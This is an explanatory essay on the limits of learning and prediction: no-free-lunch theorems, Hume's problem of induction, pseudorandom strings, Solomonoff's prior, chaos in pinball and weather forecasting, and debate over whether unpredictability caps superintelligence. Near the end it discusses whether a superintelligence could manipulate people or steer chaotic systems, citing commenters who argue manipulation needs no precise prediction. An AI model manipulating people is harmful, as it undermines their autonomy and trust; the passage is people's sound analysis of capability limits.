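Imagine a world in which untested cases bear no resemblance to tested ones. Its events form a string of 0s and 1s, and every string of a given length is equally likely. An agent sees the first two bits and must predict the third. The table lists the eight possible strings and shows how three prediction rules do on each.

| String | "Same as the second bit" | "Opposite of the second bit" | "Always 1" |
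|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 001 | wrong | right | right |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 011 | right | wrong | right |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 101 | wrong | right | right |
| 110 | wrong | right | wrong |
| 111 | right | wrong | right |
| Times right | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No other rule does better or worse. A rule gives one answer after each of the four possible beginnings (00, 01, 10 and 11). Each beginning is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another, so the rule is right once per beginning, or for four of the eight strings.

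Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, extend the count to all three predictions with the example of someone who guesses each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are 128 possible rules for guessing on three mornings. Each rule is right on all three mornings in one of the eight possible histories, on two mornings in three histories, on one morning in three histories, and on no mornings in the remaining history.

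A longer record doesn't help in this world, because every string is equally likely. Even after a thousand bits, the next one is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The chicken that used Laplace's rule could learn to expect food because it assumed instead that every frequency was equally likely. On that assumption, the three-bit strings 000 and 111 each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six have 1/12 each. Predicting that the third bit will match the second is then right 2/3 of the time, and predicting that it will differ is right 1/3 of the time. This difference comes entirely from the prior, since both predictions are right half the time when every string is equally likely.

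### Wolpert's theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version, one of several results that computer scientists call no-free-lunch theorems. Suppose there are *m* possible cases, each with a correct label of 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of some cases and has to label the others. If all 2*ᵐ* ways of labelling the cases are equally likely, then every learner *A* satisfies

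E*_f* [share of unseen cases that *A* labels wrongly] = ½,

where E*_f* is the average over all possible true labellings *f*, each with the same weight. Only unseen cases count, since a learner could simply memorize the rest. Wolpert's full version also allows the correct label to be partly random, and then averages evenly over the possible probabilities.

The result covers even methods that look absurd, such as anti-cross-validation. In cross-validation, a standard technique, a researcher holds back part of the data and picks the learning method that predicts that part best, while in anti-cross-validation the researcher picks the one that predicts it worst. By Wolpert's measure, the two do equally well on average.

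*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved a similar result for search, where an agent examines options one at a time to find a good one. If a search method does better than average on one class of problems, it does correspondingly worse on the rest. Suppose each of three boxes may or may not contain a prize, all eight arrangements are equally likely, and the agent may open two boxes. It finds at least one prize in six of the eight arrangements, whichever boxes it opens, even if it chooses the second after looking in the first. The theorem compares only methods that never examine the same option twice, so a program that keeps trying the same lock combination can still do worse than other methods.

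Everything here depends on the even average, which assumes that the past carries no information about the future, so it is not neutral. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, citing the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, point out that someone who treats all infinite strings as equally likely is certain in advance that no program could have generated the one they see.

Wolpert accepted that some methods work better than others in practice. He replied that anyone who prefers a different average has to justify it, since different averages could favour either of two methods. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer convincingly that the even average needs a justification just as much. They keep a weaker claim, which requires no average, that any fixed rule for turning data into predictions does badly in some world where another rule does well. A learner therefore needs some assumption about its world besides the data, and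 more intelligence can't remove that need.

### Hume's problem

The philosopher David Hume had made the underlying point by 1740, as the website *No Free Lunch Theorems* notes. He argued that seeing two things occur together, however often, gives us no reason to draw conclusions about cases we haven't seen. The problem of induction is how to justify such conclusions.

Logic alone can't show that patterns will continue, because a world in which they break down involves no contradiction. The no-free-lunch theorems make this half of Hume's argument precise. Experience can't show it either, because the argument that induction will keep working since it has worked so far is itself an induction, and so assumes what it is meant to prove. In the world of equally likely strings, an agent that always predicts "same again" has been right twice after seeing 000, but the next digit is still equally likely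 to be 0 or 1. Someone who expects every pattern to reverse could also defend that habit by its own standard, arguing that it has failed every time so far and so should succeed next time.

Hans Reichenbach, a 20th-century philosopher, proposed that induction is still the best bet because it will succeed if any method can. This is appealing, since in a lawless world the bet costs nothing except effort. But there are also worlds that punish induction. Suppose an agent that extrapolates patterns is right 90% of the time in a lawful world, 50% in a lawless one and 10% in a contrary one. If the lawful world has probability *p* and the contrary one *q*, its expected score is

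0.5 + 0.4(*p* − *q*),

which beats guessing only if *p* is greater than *q*. Most people find that easy to believe, but Hume's question was what justifies believing it.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 how to take any predictor that a computer can run and build a world in which it fails. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version, which builds a string of bits one at a time. Each new bit is the one to which the predictor, given the string so far, assigns the lower probability, or either bit if the probabilities are equal. The string follows a definite rule, but the predictor never gives the correct next bit a probability above 50%. A second program that contains a copy of the first could predict the string perfectly. So no program, however intelligent, can succeed in every world where some other program would.

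Another reply to Hume, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald take from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, is that every inference needs some assumption, but they don't all need the same assumption that nature is uniform. A doctor testing a drug assumes something about human bodies but nothing about the orbits of planets. Given an assumption of this kind, mathematicians can prove that some methods are better than others, and that cross-validation beats its opposite. The doctor's assumption still rests on earlier inferences with assumptions of their own, so this reply makes the problem more manageable but doesn't solve it.

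### A law that no feasible learner can find

Now suppose the world does follow laws. A short program can still produce a string that looks random to anyone without the starting number, or seed. Computer scientists call such a string pseudorandom. In a method that Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub published in 1986, the program squares a number, divides by a fixed number *N* and keeps the remainder. It outputs 1 if the remainder is odd and 0 if it is even, then squares the remainder and continues. With *N* = 253 and a seed of 3, the remainders are

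9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71, 234, …

and the bits are 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

This small example starts to repeat after 20 steps, so an agent could learn it by keeping a record. *N* is the product of two primes, here 11 and 23, but they can have hundreds of digits each. Cryptographers have proved that any efficient way to predict the next bit noticeably better than chance could be used to find the two primes efficiently. Nobody has published an efficient way to find them on ordinary computers, though a large quantum computer could do so.

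An agent can have enough data to identify a law and still be unable to find it. Suppose it knows the program of a secure pseudorandom generator and lacks only its 256-bit seed. After 300 bits of output, almost certainly only one seed fits the record. But there are 2²⁵⁶ seeds, and trying them all at a billion billion per second would take more than 10⁴¹ times the age of the universe. If the agent's results depend on predicting the bits, it does no better than guessing by coin toss, while a much less intelligent agent that happens to have the seed predicts every bit correctly.

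Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant used a similar idea in 1989 to show that whole classes of fairly simple rules are unlearnable in practice. With public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the holder of a secret key can read it. A learner can therefore easily make as many examples as it needs by encrypting bits it chooses and recording which bit went into each coded message. If it could learn from these examples to read new messages even slightly better than chance, it would have broken the encryption. Yet a logical formula of modest size, with the key built in, can decrypt the messages. As long as the encryption is secure, no feasible learner can find this rule, whatever form its model takes.

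These results assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. At a minimum, P must differ from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but not find quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, report that most computer scientists believe this, though no one has proved it. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a related conjecture about algebra, VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for P ≠ NP. Even a proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't guarantee secure generators, because cryptography needs problems that are hard in typical cases, and P ≠ NP concerns only the worst cases.

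A particular code may also be weaker than it looks. Parekh (2026), in *AI’s Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption’s Door*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that AI companies have privately disclosed previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption, although government agencies see no immediate and widespread threat. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, expects AI companies to publish a major theoretical advance in codebreaking soon, but one that poses no imminent danger to systems in use.

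Whether a world is learnable therefore depends partly on the learner. A good enough mathematician may find a shortcut for predicting a string that looks random. But if secure generators exist, a longer seed can always make the string unpredictable to that mathematician again, so for any given agent there will be lawful worlds in which it gains nothing from its intelligence.

### Solomonoff's prior

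The case that our world is different often starts with Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more trust. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this into a prior in 1964. In his prior, a general-purpose computer runs a program chosen by coin tosses, and the probability of a string is the chance that the computer's output begins with it. A particular program of *k* bits has probability 2⁻*ᵏ* of being chosen, so each extra bit halves its weight, as in Legg and Hutter's measure.

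An agent that starts with this prior and updates by Bayes' rule learns remarkably fast. If a law has a prior weight of *w*, the agent's total loss is at most

−log₂ *w*

bits greater than that of someone who knew the law from the start. The loss on each bit is −log₂ of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened, so a probability of ½ or less costs at least one bit. If a program of 100 bits generates the string exactly, the agent will give the correct next bit a probability of ½ or less at most 100 times, however long the string goes on. Even the pseudorandom string would defeat it only for a while. If the generator and its seed fit into 2,000 bits, it would make at most 2,000 such mistakes.

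But no computer can run Solomonoff's method. Putnam's construction shows that no program can learn every string that a program can generate. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities by doing more and more computation, but it can't calculate how close it has come. Sterkenburg points out that every approximation a computer could use in practice loses the method's performance guarantee.

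The probabilities also depend on the choice of general-purpose computer. Switching computers changes the length of every program by at most a fixed amount. This matters little in the long run, but the amount can be as large as one likes, so two computers can give very different predictions for any particular string. Leike and Hutter used this freedom to build their dogmatic prior.

The guarantee also assumes that some program generates the data, or at least the probabilities behind it, which may not be true of nature. Sterkenburg also doubts that the method supports Occam's razor, since the proof requires only that every candidate law gets some weight above zero, not that simple laws get more. A partial answer is that the weights can't add up to more than 1, so any prior over infinitely many programs must give very little weight to nearly all the long ones. But it can still give a few complicated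 laws more weight than the simple ones. Solomonoff's work shows how an agent with unlimited computing power could learn a computable world, but leaves open whether a real agent can learn ours.

### Why physics might be easy to learn

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, look to physics to explain how neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting numbers, can manage with so few of them. There are 2^(2ⁿ) yes-or-no functions of *n* yes-or-no inputs. Specifying an arbitrary one takes 2ⁿ bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the universe once *n* passes 260. Yet networks with a few million numbers can tell cats from dogs in pictures with a million pixels.

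Their explanation is that physical processes produce a tiny and unusually simple subset of the possible functions. The formulas of fundamental physics typically multiply no more than four quantities together. Things directly affect only what is next to them, and the same laws hold at every place and time. Lin and colleagues use the example of a microphone that records air pressure at *n* successive moments to show how much these properties simplify the functions. The table applies their count to 1,000 moments.

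| Assumption added | Numbers needed to describe the probabilities |
|---|---|
| The formula multiplies at most two pressures together | 501,501 |
| Each pressure is directly linked only to its neighbours | about 2,000 |
| The same rule holds at every moment | 3 |

Complicated things also tend to arise through a series of simpler steps. An animal's species influences its shape and colour, which together with its posture determine how light reflects from it, and a camera turns that light into pixels. A neural network with many layers can work back through these steps one at a time.

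Lin and colleagues note that simple laws can still produce data with no simple description if an observer sees only some of the quantities involved, or sees them after a complicated transformation. Encryption is one such transformation, and it runs on hardware that obeys the same physics as everything else. Simple laws can also be hard to use for forecasting, as in chaotic systems.

Their argument is mainly about whether a network of reasonable size can represent a function. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) objects that the more interesting question is how networks find the functions that work. Kearns and Valiant's result shows why this matters, since a small formula can decrypt the messages but no feasible learner can find it. The argument from physics also assumes known physical laws, which people learned by induction. It can explain why learning works if those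 laws keep holding, but it gives no independent reason to expect that they will.

### Real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, test the even average directly by measuring how far real data can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hardly any strings have a program much shorter than themselves, because there aren't enough short programs to go round. For a string of *n* random bits,

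P(complexity ≤ *n* − *k*) ≤ 2^(1−*k*),

so the chance of saving even 21 bits is less than one in a million.

Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on real datasets to label pictures and rows of tables, then used the networks to compress the correct labels. On most of the datasets, the compressed labels and the network together took up far less space than the labels alone. This would almost never happen if every possible labeling were equally likely, as Wolpert's average assumes.

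The datasets also seem to share some structure. A network designed for images did well on tables of data, such as flight delays, after the researchers turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. Language models favored simple sequences even before training, when their weights were still random. A bias toward simplicity thus seems to help across very different subjects, which is what general intelligence needs.

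But these datasets aren't random samples of the world. People collect and share them largely because they expect to find a pattern. Compression also measures order only in data that already exists, so it doesn't answer Hume's question of whether the next case will follow the same pattern. Nor does a failure to compress data prove that it has no pattern. A short program can generate a pseudorandom file, but the file looks incompressible to anyone who can't find the seed. In general, no one can prove that a long string lacks a short program, so an agent that finds no law can't be sure there isn't one.

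### Minds and the worlds that produce them

There may be a reason that thinking creatures live in a world they can learn about. In a world where no prediction rule beats chance, an animal without a brain would do just as well as one with a brain and need less food, so natural selection would work against brains.

Evolution also needs regularity. Gyges points out in *Counting Arguments and AI* that evolution works because things that function tend to resemble other things that function. The proteins that detect red and green light, for example, are about 96% similar, so a few mutations can turn one into the other. If every small change had an unrelated effect, selection could not accumulate improvements. A mind might still form by chance in a lawless world, but nothing would keep it working.

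Any evolved mind should therefore expect learning to have worked in its past, at least for matters that affected its ancestors' survival. This makes the success of learning less surprising, but it also weakens it as evidence that lawful worlds are common, because no minds would have evolved in lawless worlds to observe learning fail. Past success also doesn't show that the laws will continue to hold, since a world whose laws last forever and one whose laws fail next week would have produced the same minds with the same memories. The argument also relies on evolutionary biology, which itself depends on induction, so using it to justify induction would be circular.

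Survival can't explain all of the success, though. Our ancestors had to predict animals, weather and one another, but they gained nothing from understanding atoms or distant galaxies. People have found laws for these too, so much more of the world is learnable than our ancestors needed to survive.

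## Pinball and the weather

An agent may know every law that governs its world and still be unable to predict it. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that knew all the forces of nature and the position of everything at one instant, and could calculate whatever follows. Laplace wrote that for it "nothing would be uncertain", and the future would be as plain as the past. Later writers called this mind Laplace's demon.

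The demon has the right laws, unlimited computing power and a perfect description of the present. An intelligent agent can hope to find the laws and build faster computers, but it has to measure the present, and measurements always contain some error. A small error usually does little harm. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) points out that in a chaotic system the error grows exponentially, so an approximate description of the present soon stops giving even an approximate forecast.

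### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example using only simple geometry. Three discs stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius *R* of 2 cm, and the gap *L* between any two is 5 cm. A ball moves at a constant speed, and the player wants it to bounce between the discs for as long as possible.

Picture two possible paths of the ball, parallel and a tiny distance *d* apart. Because the disc is curved, the two paths meet its surface at slightly different angles. The difference is at least *d*/*R*, and the bounce doubles it, so the paths leave the disc with directions that differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, the distance between them is at least

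*L* × 2*d*/*R* = (2*L*/*R*) × *d* = 5*d*.

Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by five or more. If the player knows the ball's starting position to within 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, the error after 12 bounces is at least

5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ m ≈ 0.024 m, or 2.4 cm.

This is more than the radius of a disc, so if one path hits the centre of a disc, the other misses it. Heninger ignores errors in the ball's initial velocity, which would make a real ball unpredictable even sooner.

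The same formula gives the prediction horizon, the number of bounces before a starting error *d*₀ grows to 2 cm:

*N* = log(2 cm / *d*₀) / log 5.

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the precision, a thousandfold better measurement buys only about four more bounces, wherever one starts.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces until it reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
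| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |
| A ten-millionth of an atom | 21.9 |

Heninger treats an atom's width as the finest precision that physics allows, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes an object's velocity less certain the more exact its position is. This limit is too coarse for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at a metre per second, the principle would allow a starting error as small as about 10⁻¹⁷ m (the last row of the table). In practice, jostling atoms on the surfaces of the ball and discs would probably spoil the forecast earlier. But even if Heninger's limit is ten million times too coarse, correcting it would let us predict only ten more bounces.

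### Two weeks of weather

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across this kind of sensitivity in 1961. He restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that gave the numbers to three decimal places instead of six, and the new run soon looked nothing like the old one. heise online's *Forget the weather forecast for 14 days* describes an even simpler system that Lorenz studied, in which air warms from below, rises, cools and sinks again. Small inaccuracies at the start led to large ones later in that system too.

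In a system like pinball, better measurements always extend the forecast a little. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the atmosphere is worse than this, because small disturbances grow faster than large ones. As a simplified example, suppose an error takes six days to spread from the largest storm systems to the whole planet, three days to reach the largest storm systems from the next size down, and half as long at each smaller size. The total is

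6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 days.

Measuring ever smaller features adds more terms to the sum, but the total never passes 12 days. Researchers often use the name "butterfly effect" for this fixed limit, as well as for sensitivity to small errors.

The usual estimate of the limit on weather forecasting is two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this estimate to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early model in which errors doubled every five days. Modern simulations give similar figures. According to Penn State, Fuqing Zhang's team gave two leading weather models near-perfect starting data and got reasonable forecasts up to about two weeks ahead.

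Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether better data would keep extending the forecast. They ran a physics-based model with starting errors ranging from the size of today's down to a thousandth of that. The forecast horizon grew steadily as the errors shrank to about a tenth of today's. Further reductions helped less and less, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. Tiny errors grew fastest in areas of storms and heavy rain, where two nearly identical simulations can have completely different clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread outwards.

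Forecasters are still some way from this limit. In a presentation at ECMWF, the European weather centre, Craig put the centre's own horizon at 7 days, the horizon of a perfect model with today's data at 8.5 days, and the limit at 13. With a perfect model, cutting today's starting errors to a tenth would add the remaining 4 to 5 days. Further cuts would add almost nothing because of the butterfly effect. If errors instead grew at the same rate however small they were, a hundredfold cut would add about 9 days and a thousandfold cut about 13.5.

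### A month ahead, with hindsight

Research with AI weather models has reopened the question of where the limit lies. Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model trained on past weather records. They ran forecasts from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 times in 2020 and compared each one with what had happened. They then worked backwards to find small changes to the starting state that would have improved the forecast, and repeated this many times.

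The changes cut the forecast error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every forecast. They were about as large as the usual errors in weather records. In a longer version of the experiment, with 61 starting times, forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

Nobody could have made these forecasts in 2020, because finding the right starting state required knowing the weather in the following weeks. But Vonich and Hakim argued that if such starting states exist, the large-scale weather must be predictable that far ahead, even if nobody can find them in time.

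This follows only if the changes corrected errors in the weather records. They might instead have compensated for faults in GraphCast, as an archer whose bow shoots left can hit the target by aiming right. When Vonich and Hakim gave the altered starting states to a different AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error in its four-day forecasts fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. So at least part of the improvement was specific to GraphCast.

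Vonich and Hakim (2026) added to this doubt in a later experiment, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting state unchanged and adjusted GraphCast itself, separately for each forecast. Their correction had only about 0.25% as many adjustable numbers as the model, but it improved ten-day forecasts about as much as changing the starting state had. So we can't tell from a close fit to known weather whether the error came from the data or the model.

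Vonich and Hakim also tried keeping a change to the starting state only if it helped both models. The altered starting state then cut GraphCast's error by 31% instead of 79%, and Pangu-Weather's by 21% instead of 14%. Some of the correction is probably real, since even the unrestricted changes, which were chosen without using Pangu-Weather, cut its error by 14%. But the two models may share some faults. The researchers now say they are less certain that their 30-day result points to a longer limit, because it may partly reflect overfitting to the accidents of one particular month.

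The AI models are also poor evidence about the butterfly effect because they don't reproduce it. Selz and Craig tested six of them. In some, each reduction in the starting error lengthened the forecast by the same amount, as if there were no limit. Others seemed to have a limit, but it came from numerical noise. In two of these, the noise disappeared when the researchers ran the model on a different type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports that four AI models that forecast probabilities also reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors poorly.

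Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues offer an explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). They argue that a model trained on daily snapshots learns the average effect of small, fast events on large weather patterns without following those events, so it avoids the errors that come from predicting them. They tested Pangu-Weather, which comes in four versions that predict 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours at a time, and ran each version on its own. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, tiny errors grew rapidly, much as they do in a physics-based model, and the forecasts were useful for only 2 days.

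Part of the difference may arise simply because the 1-hour version makes 24 predictions for every one the 24-hour version makes, and small errors compound. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same trade-off in an artificial system of fast and slow variables. Errors grew about eight times more slowly in a network given only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, than in the system itself.

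For now, the two-week limit on day-by-day forecasts is the better-supported estimate. But the evidence for it also comes from simulations, and no one has yet measured the atmosphere precisely enough to test it directly.

### Data, computing and physics

A forecaster trying to predict further ahead may lack data, computing power or a good method, or may have reached a limit set by physics. Greater intelligence helps most with improving the method. From 2002 to 2018, the European centre's forecasts gained 1.1 days of lead time. A fixed version of the forecasting system, run on each year's observations, gained only 0.3 days, so about three quarters of the progress came from better models and better use of the measurements.

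Computing power also limits forecasts. Hakim (2025) reports that the search for better starting states failed at about 14 days using 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, it reached about 32 days before the computer ran out of memory. Selz and Craig couldn't test the 12-to-13-day limit with their most detailed model because it would have needed too much computing power.

Computing can sometimes make up for a shortage of data. Weather records cover only a few decades, too few to show many examples of slow changes in the climate. *Long-Range Distillation* (2025) describes a forecasting model that learned from more than 10,000 years of weather simulated by another AI model. After some adjustment to real conditions, it forecast weeks to months ahead about as well as the European centre's system, and training on more simulated years improved it. But the simulated years can't correct errors in the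 model that produced them.

None of this removes the physical limit, but forecasters can predict more than two weeks ahead if they predict something less detailed. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather and leave out the fine detail. Its forecasts were about as good overall as the European centre's physics-based ones, and better on several measures five to six weeks ahead. The 40-day monsoon forecast in Telangana was also less detailed in this way.

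### Ceilings on intelligence

Heninger and Johnson argue that people may already be close to the best possible performance at a task, either because it is easy, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so hard that no intelligence could do much better. They argue that chaos makes many predictions this hard, so even a superintelligence, by which they mean a mind with unlimited cognitive ability that still obeys the laws of physics, could not predict much better than people do. Without better predictions to plan with, they say, intelligence becomes much less useful.

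Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, made a similar argument in 2016. Anyone who forecasts a series of events eventually reaches a point where the future is too uncertain to compute. "Further computational power doesn't help you in this instance, because uncertainty dominates," he wrote. He concluded that there is probably a limit to how intelligent anything can be.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that prediction has limits but doubts that people are near them. The best human forecasters can see about three times as far ahead as others, so ordinary forecasters can't have reached the limit. Weather forecasting also supports this view, since forecasts reach 7 days ahead out of a possible 13. The gap is larger in pinball, where someone who knows the ball's position to within a millimetre can predict two bounces out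 of a possible 12 or more.

But Lawrence is right that such gaps are hard to close. Predicting each extra bounce requires five times the precision, so an agent with a million times the resources of another may predict only eight or nine more bounces. If the uncertainty comes from missing measurements, a faster computer doesn't help.

Averages are a partial exception to the ceiling, as Heninger and Johnson acknowledge. In simple chaotic systems, long-run frequencies are stable even though individual events are unpredictable, so an arcade owner can know roughly how long a game of pinball lasts. In more complicated systems, the frequencies may also shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started. Human history may be like this. Sotala quotes the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who ask what the 20th century would have been like if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler,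 Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody could work out how from the records of earlier centuries.

### Getting results without long forecasts

Heninger's own account of skilled pinball players points to a weakness in the argument about ceilings. These players catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and repeat. They don't try to predict the ball's path among the discs. They score far more points than beginners, even though they can't predict 12 bounces any better.

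Heninger regards this as a sign of the ceiling, since players have to avoid the chaotic part of the table. A critic commenting on LessWrong's copy of the essay, *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, gives the same behaviour as an example of what intelligence is for. The critic sees intelligence as the ability to make intended results more likely, with prediction as only one means to it. Another commenter adds that a sensible agent would look for plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. The critics have the stronger argument about outcomes, because the skilled player has used intelligence to find the part of the table where a short forecast is enough.

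An agent that can't avoid the chaos can often correct its course. Suppose a player could see the ball to within 0.1 mm after every bounce and nudge it back towards the intended path. The error would grow to 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the next correction would reduce it to 0.1 mm again. The player could repeat this for a hundred bounces. Predicting all hundred in advance would require knowing the starting position to within about 10⁻⁷² m, far below any length that has a clear meaning in physics.

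Frequent correction can also make up for imprecise measurement. To keep the error below 1 mm, a player who checks after every bounce needs a precision of 0.2 mm. A player who checks only after every third bounce needs 0.008 mm, which is 25 times finer. An agent with poor instruments and quick reactions may therefore do as well as one that has excellent instruments but rarely acts. A commenter on LessWrong argues that a weaker agent can, by correcting often, undo the effects of a more intelligent opponent's single, well-planned push.

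Chaos also makes small pushes powerful. To move the ball by a centimetre eight bounces later, a player needs to shift it by at most

1 cm / 5⁸ ≈ 26 nanometres

now. Something similar happens with typhoons, at least in simulations. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes using an AI weather model to find the small changes in starting conditions that would most alter a typhoon's forecast track. The same changes also had a strong effect in a physics-based model.

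An agent that knows a chaotic system well enough can send it wherever it likes with very little force, so one critic concludes that such systems are "steerable". That much knowledge would also let the agent predict the system. A player who knows the ball's position only to within a micrometre can still change where it ends up by nudging it 26 nanometres, but can't tell where it would have gone otherwise or where it will go now. A single early push is therefore useful only within the prediction horizon. Beyond that, the agent has to keep watching and pushing, and if it loses contact with the system, its influence soon becomes as unpredictable as everything else.

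Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation by a superintelligence, since no one could predict exactly how a person would respond. A commenter replies that people manipulate one another all the time without such predictions. This seems right, because a swindler needs only a story that works on enough people and can change it when someone looks doubtful. But another commenter notes that if a manipulator has to keep renewing its influence, a person may be able to escape by going somewhere out of reach.

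Limits on prediction affect outcomes most when an agent must commit now to something that depends on one distant event and can't adjust later. Even then, the agent can often protect itself. A couple who must set the date of an outdoor wedding a year ahead can't know whether it will rain, but they can choose the driest month and reserve a tent. If they instead bet with a friend on whether it will rain that day, and both sides know how often it rains at that time of year, greater intelligence gives neither side an advantage.
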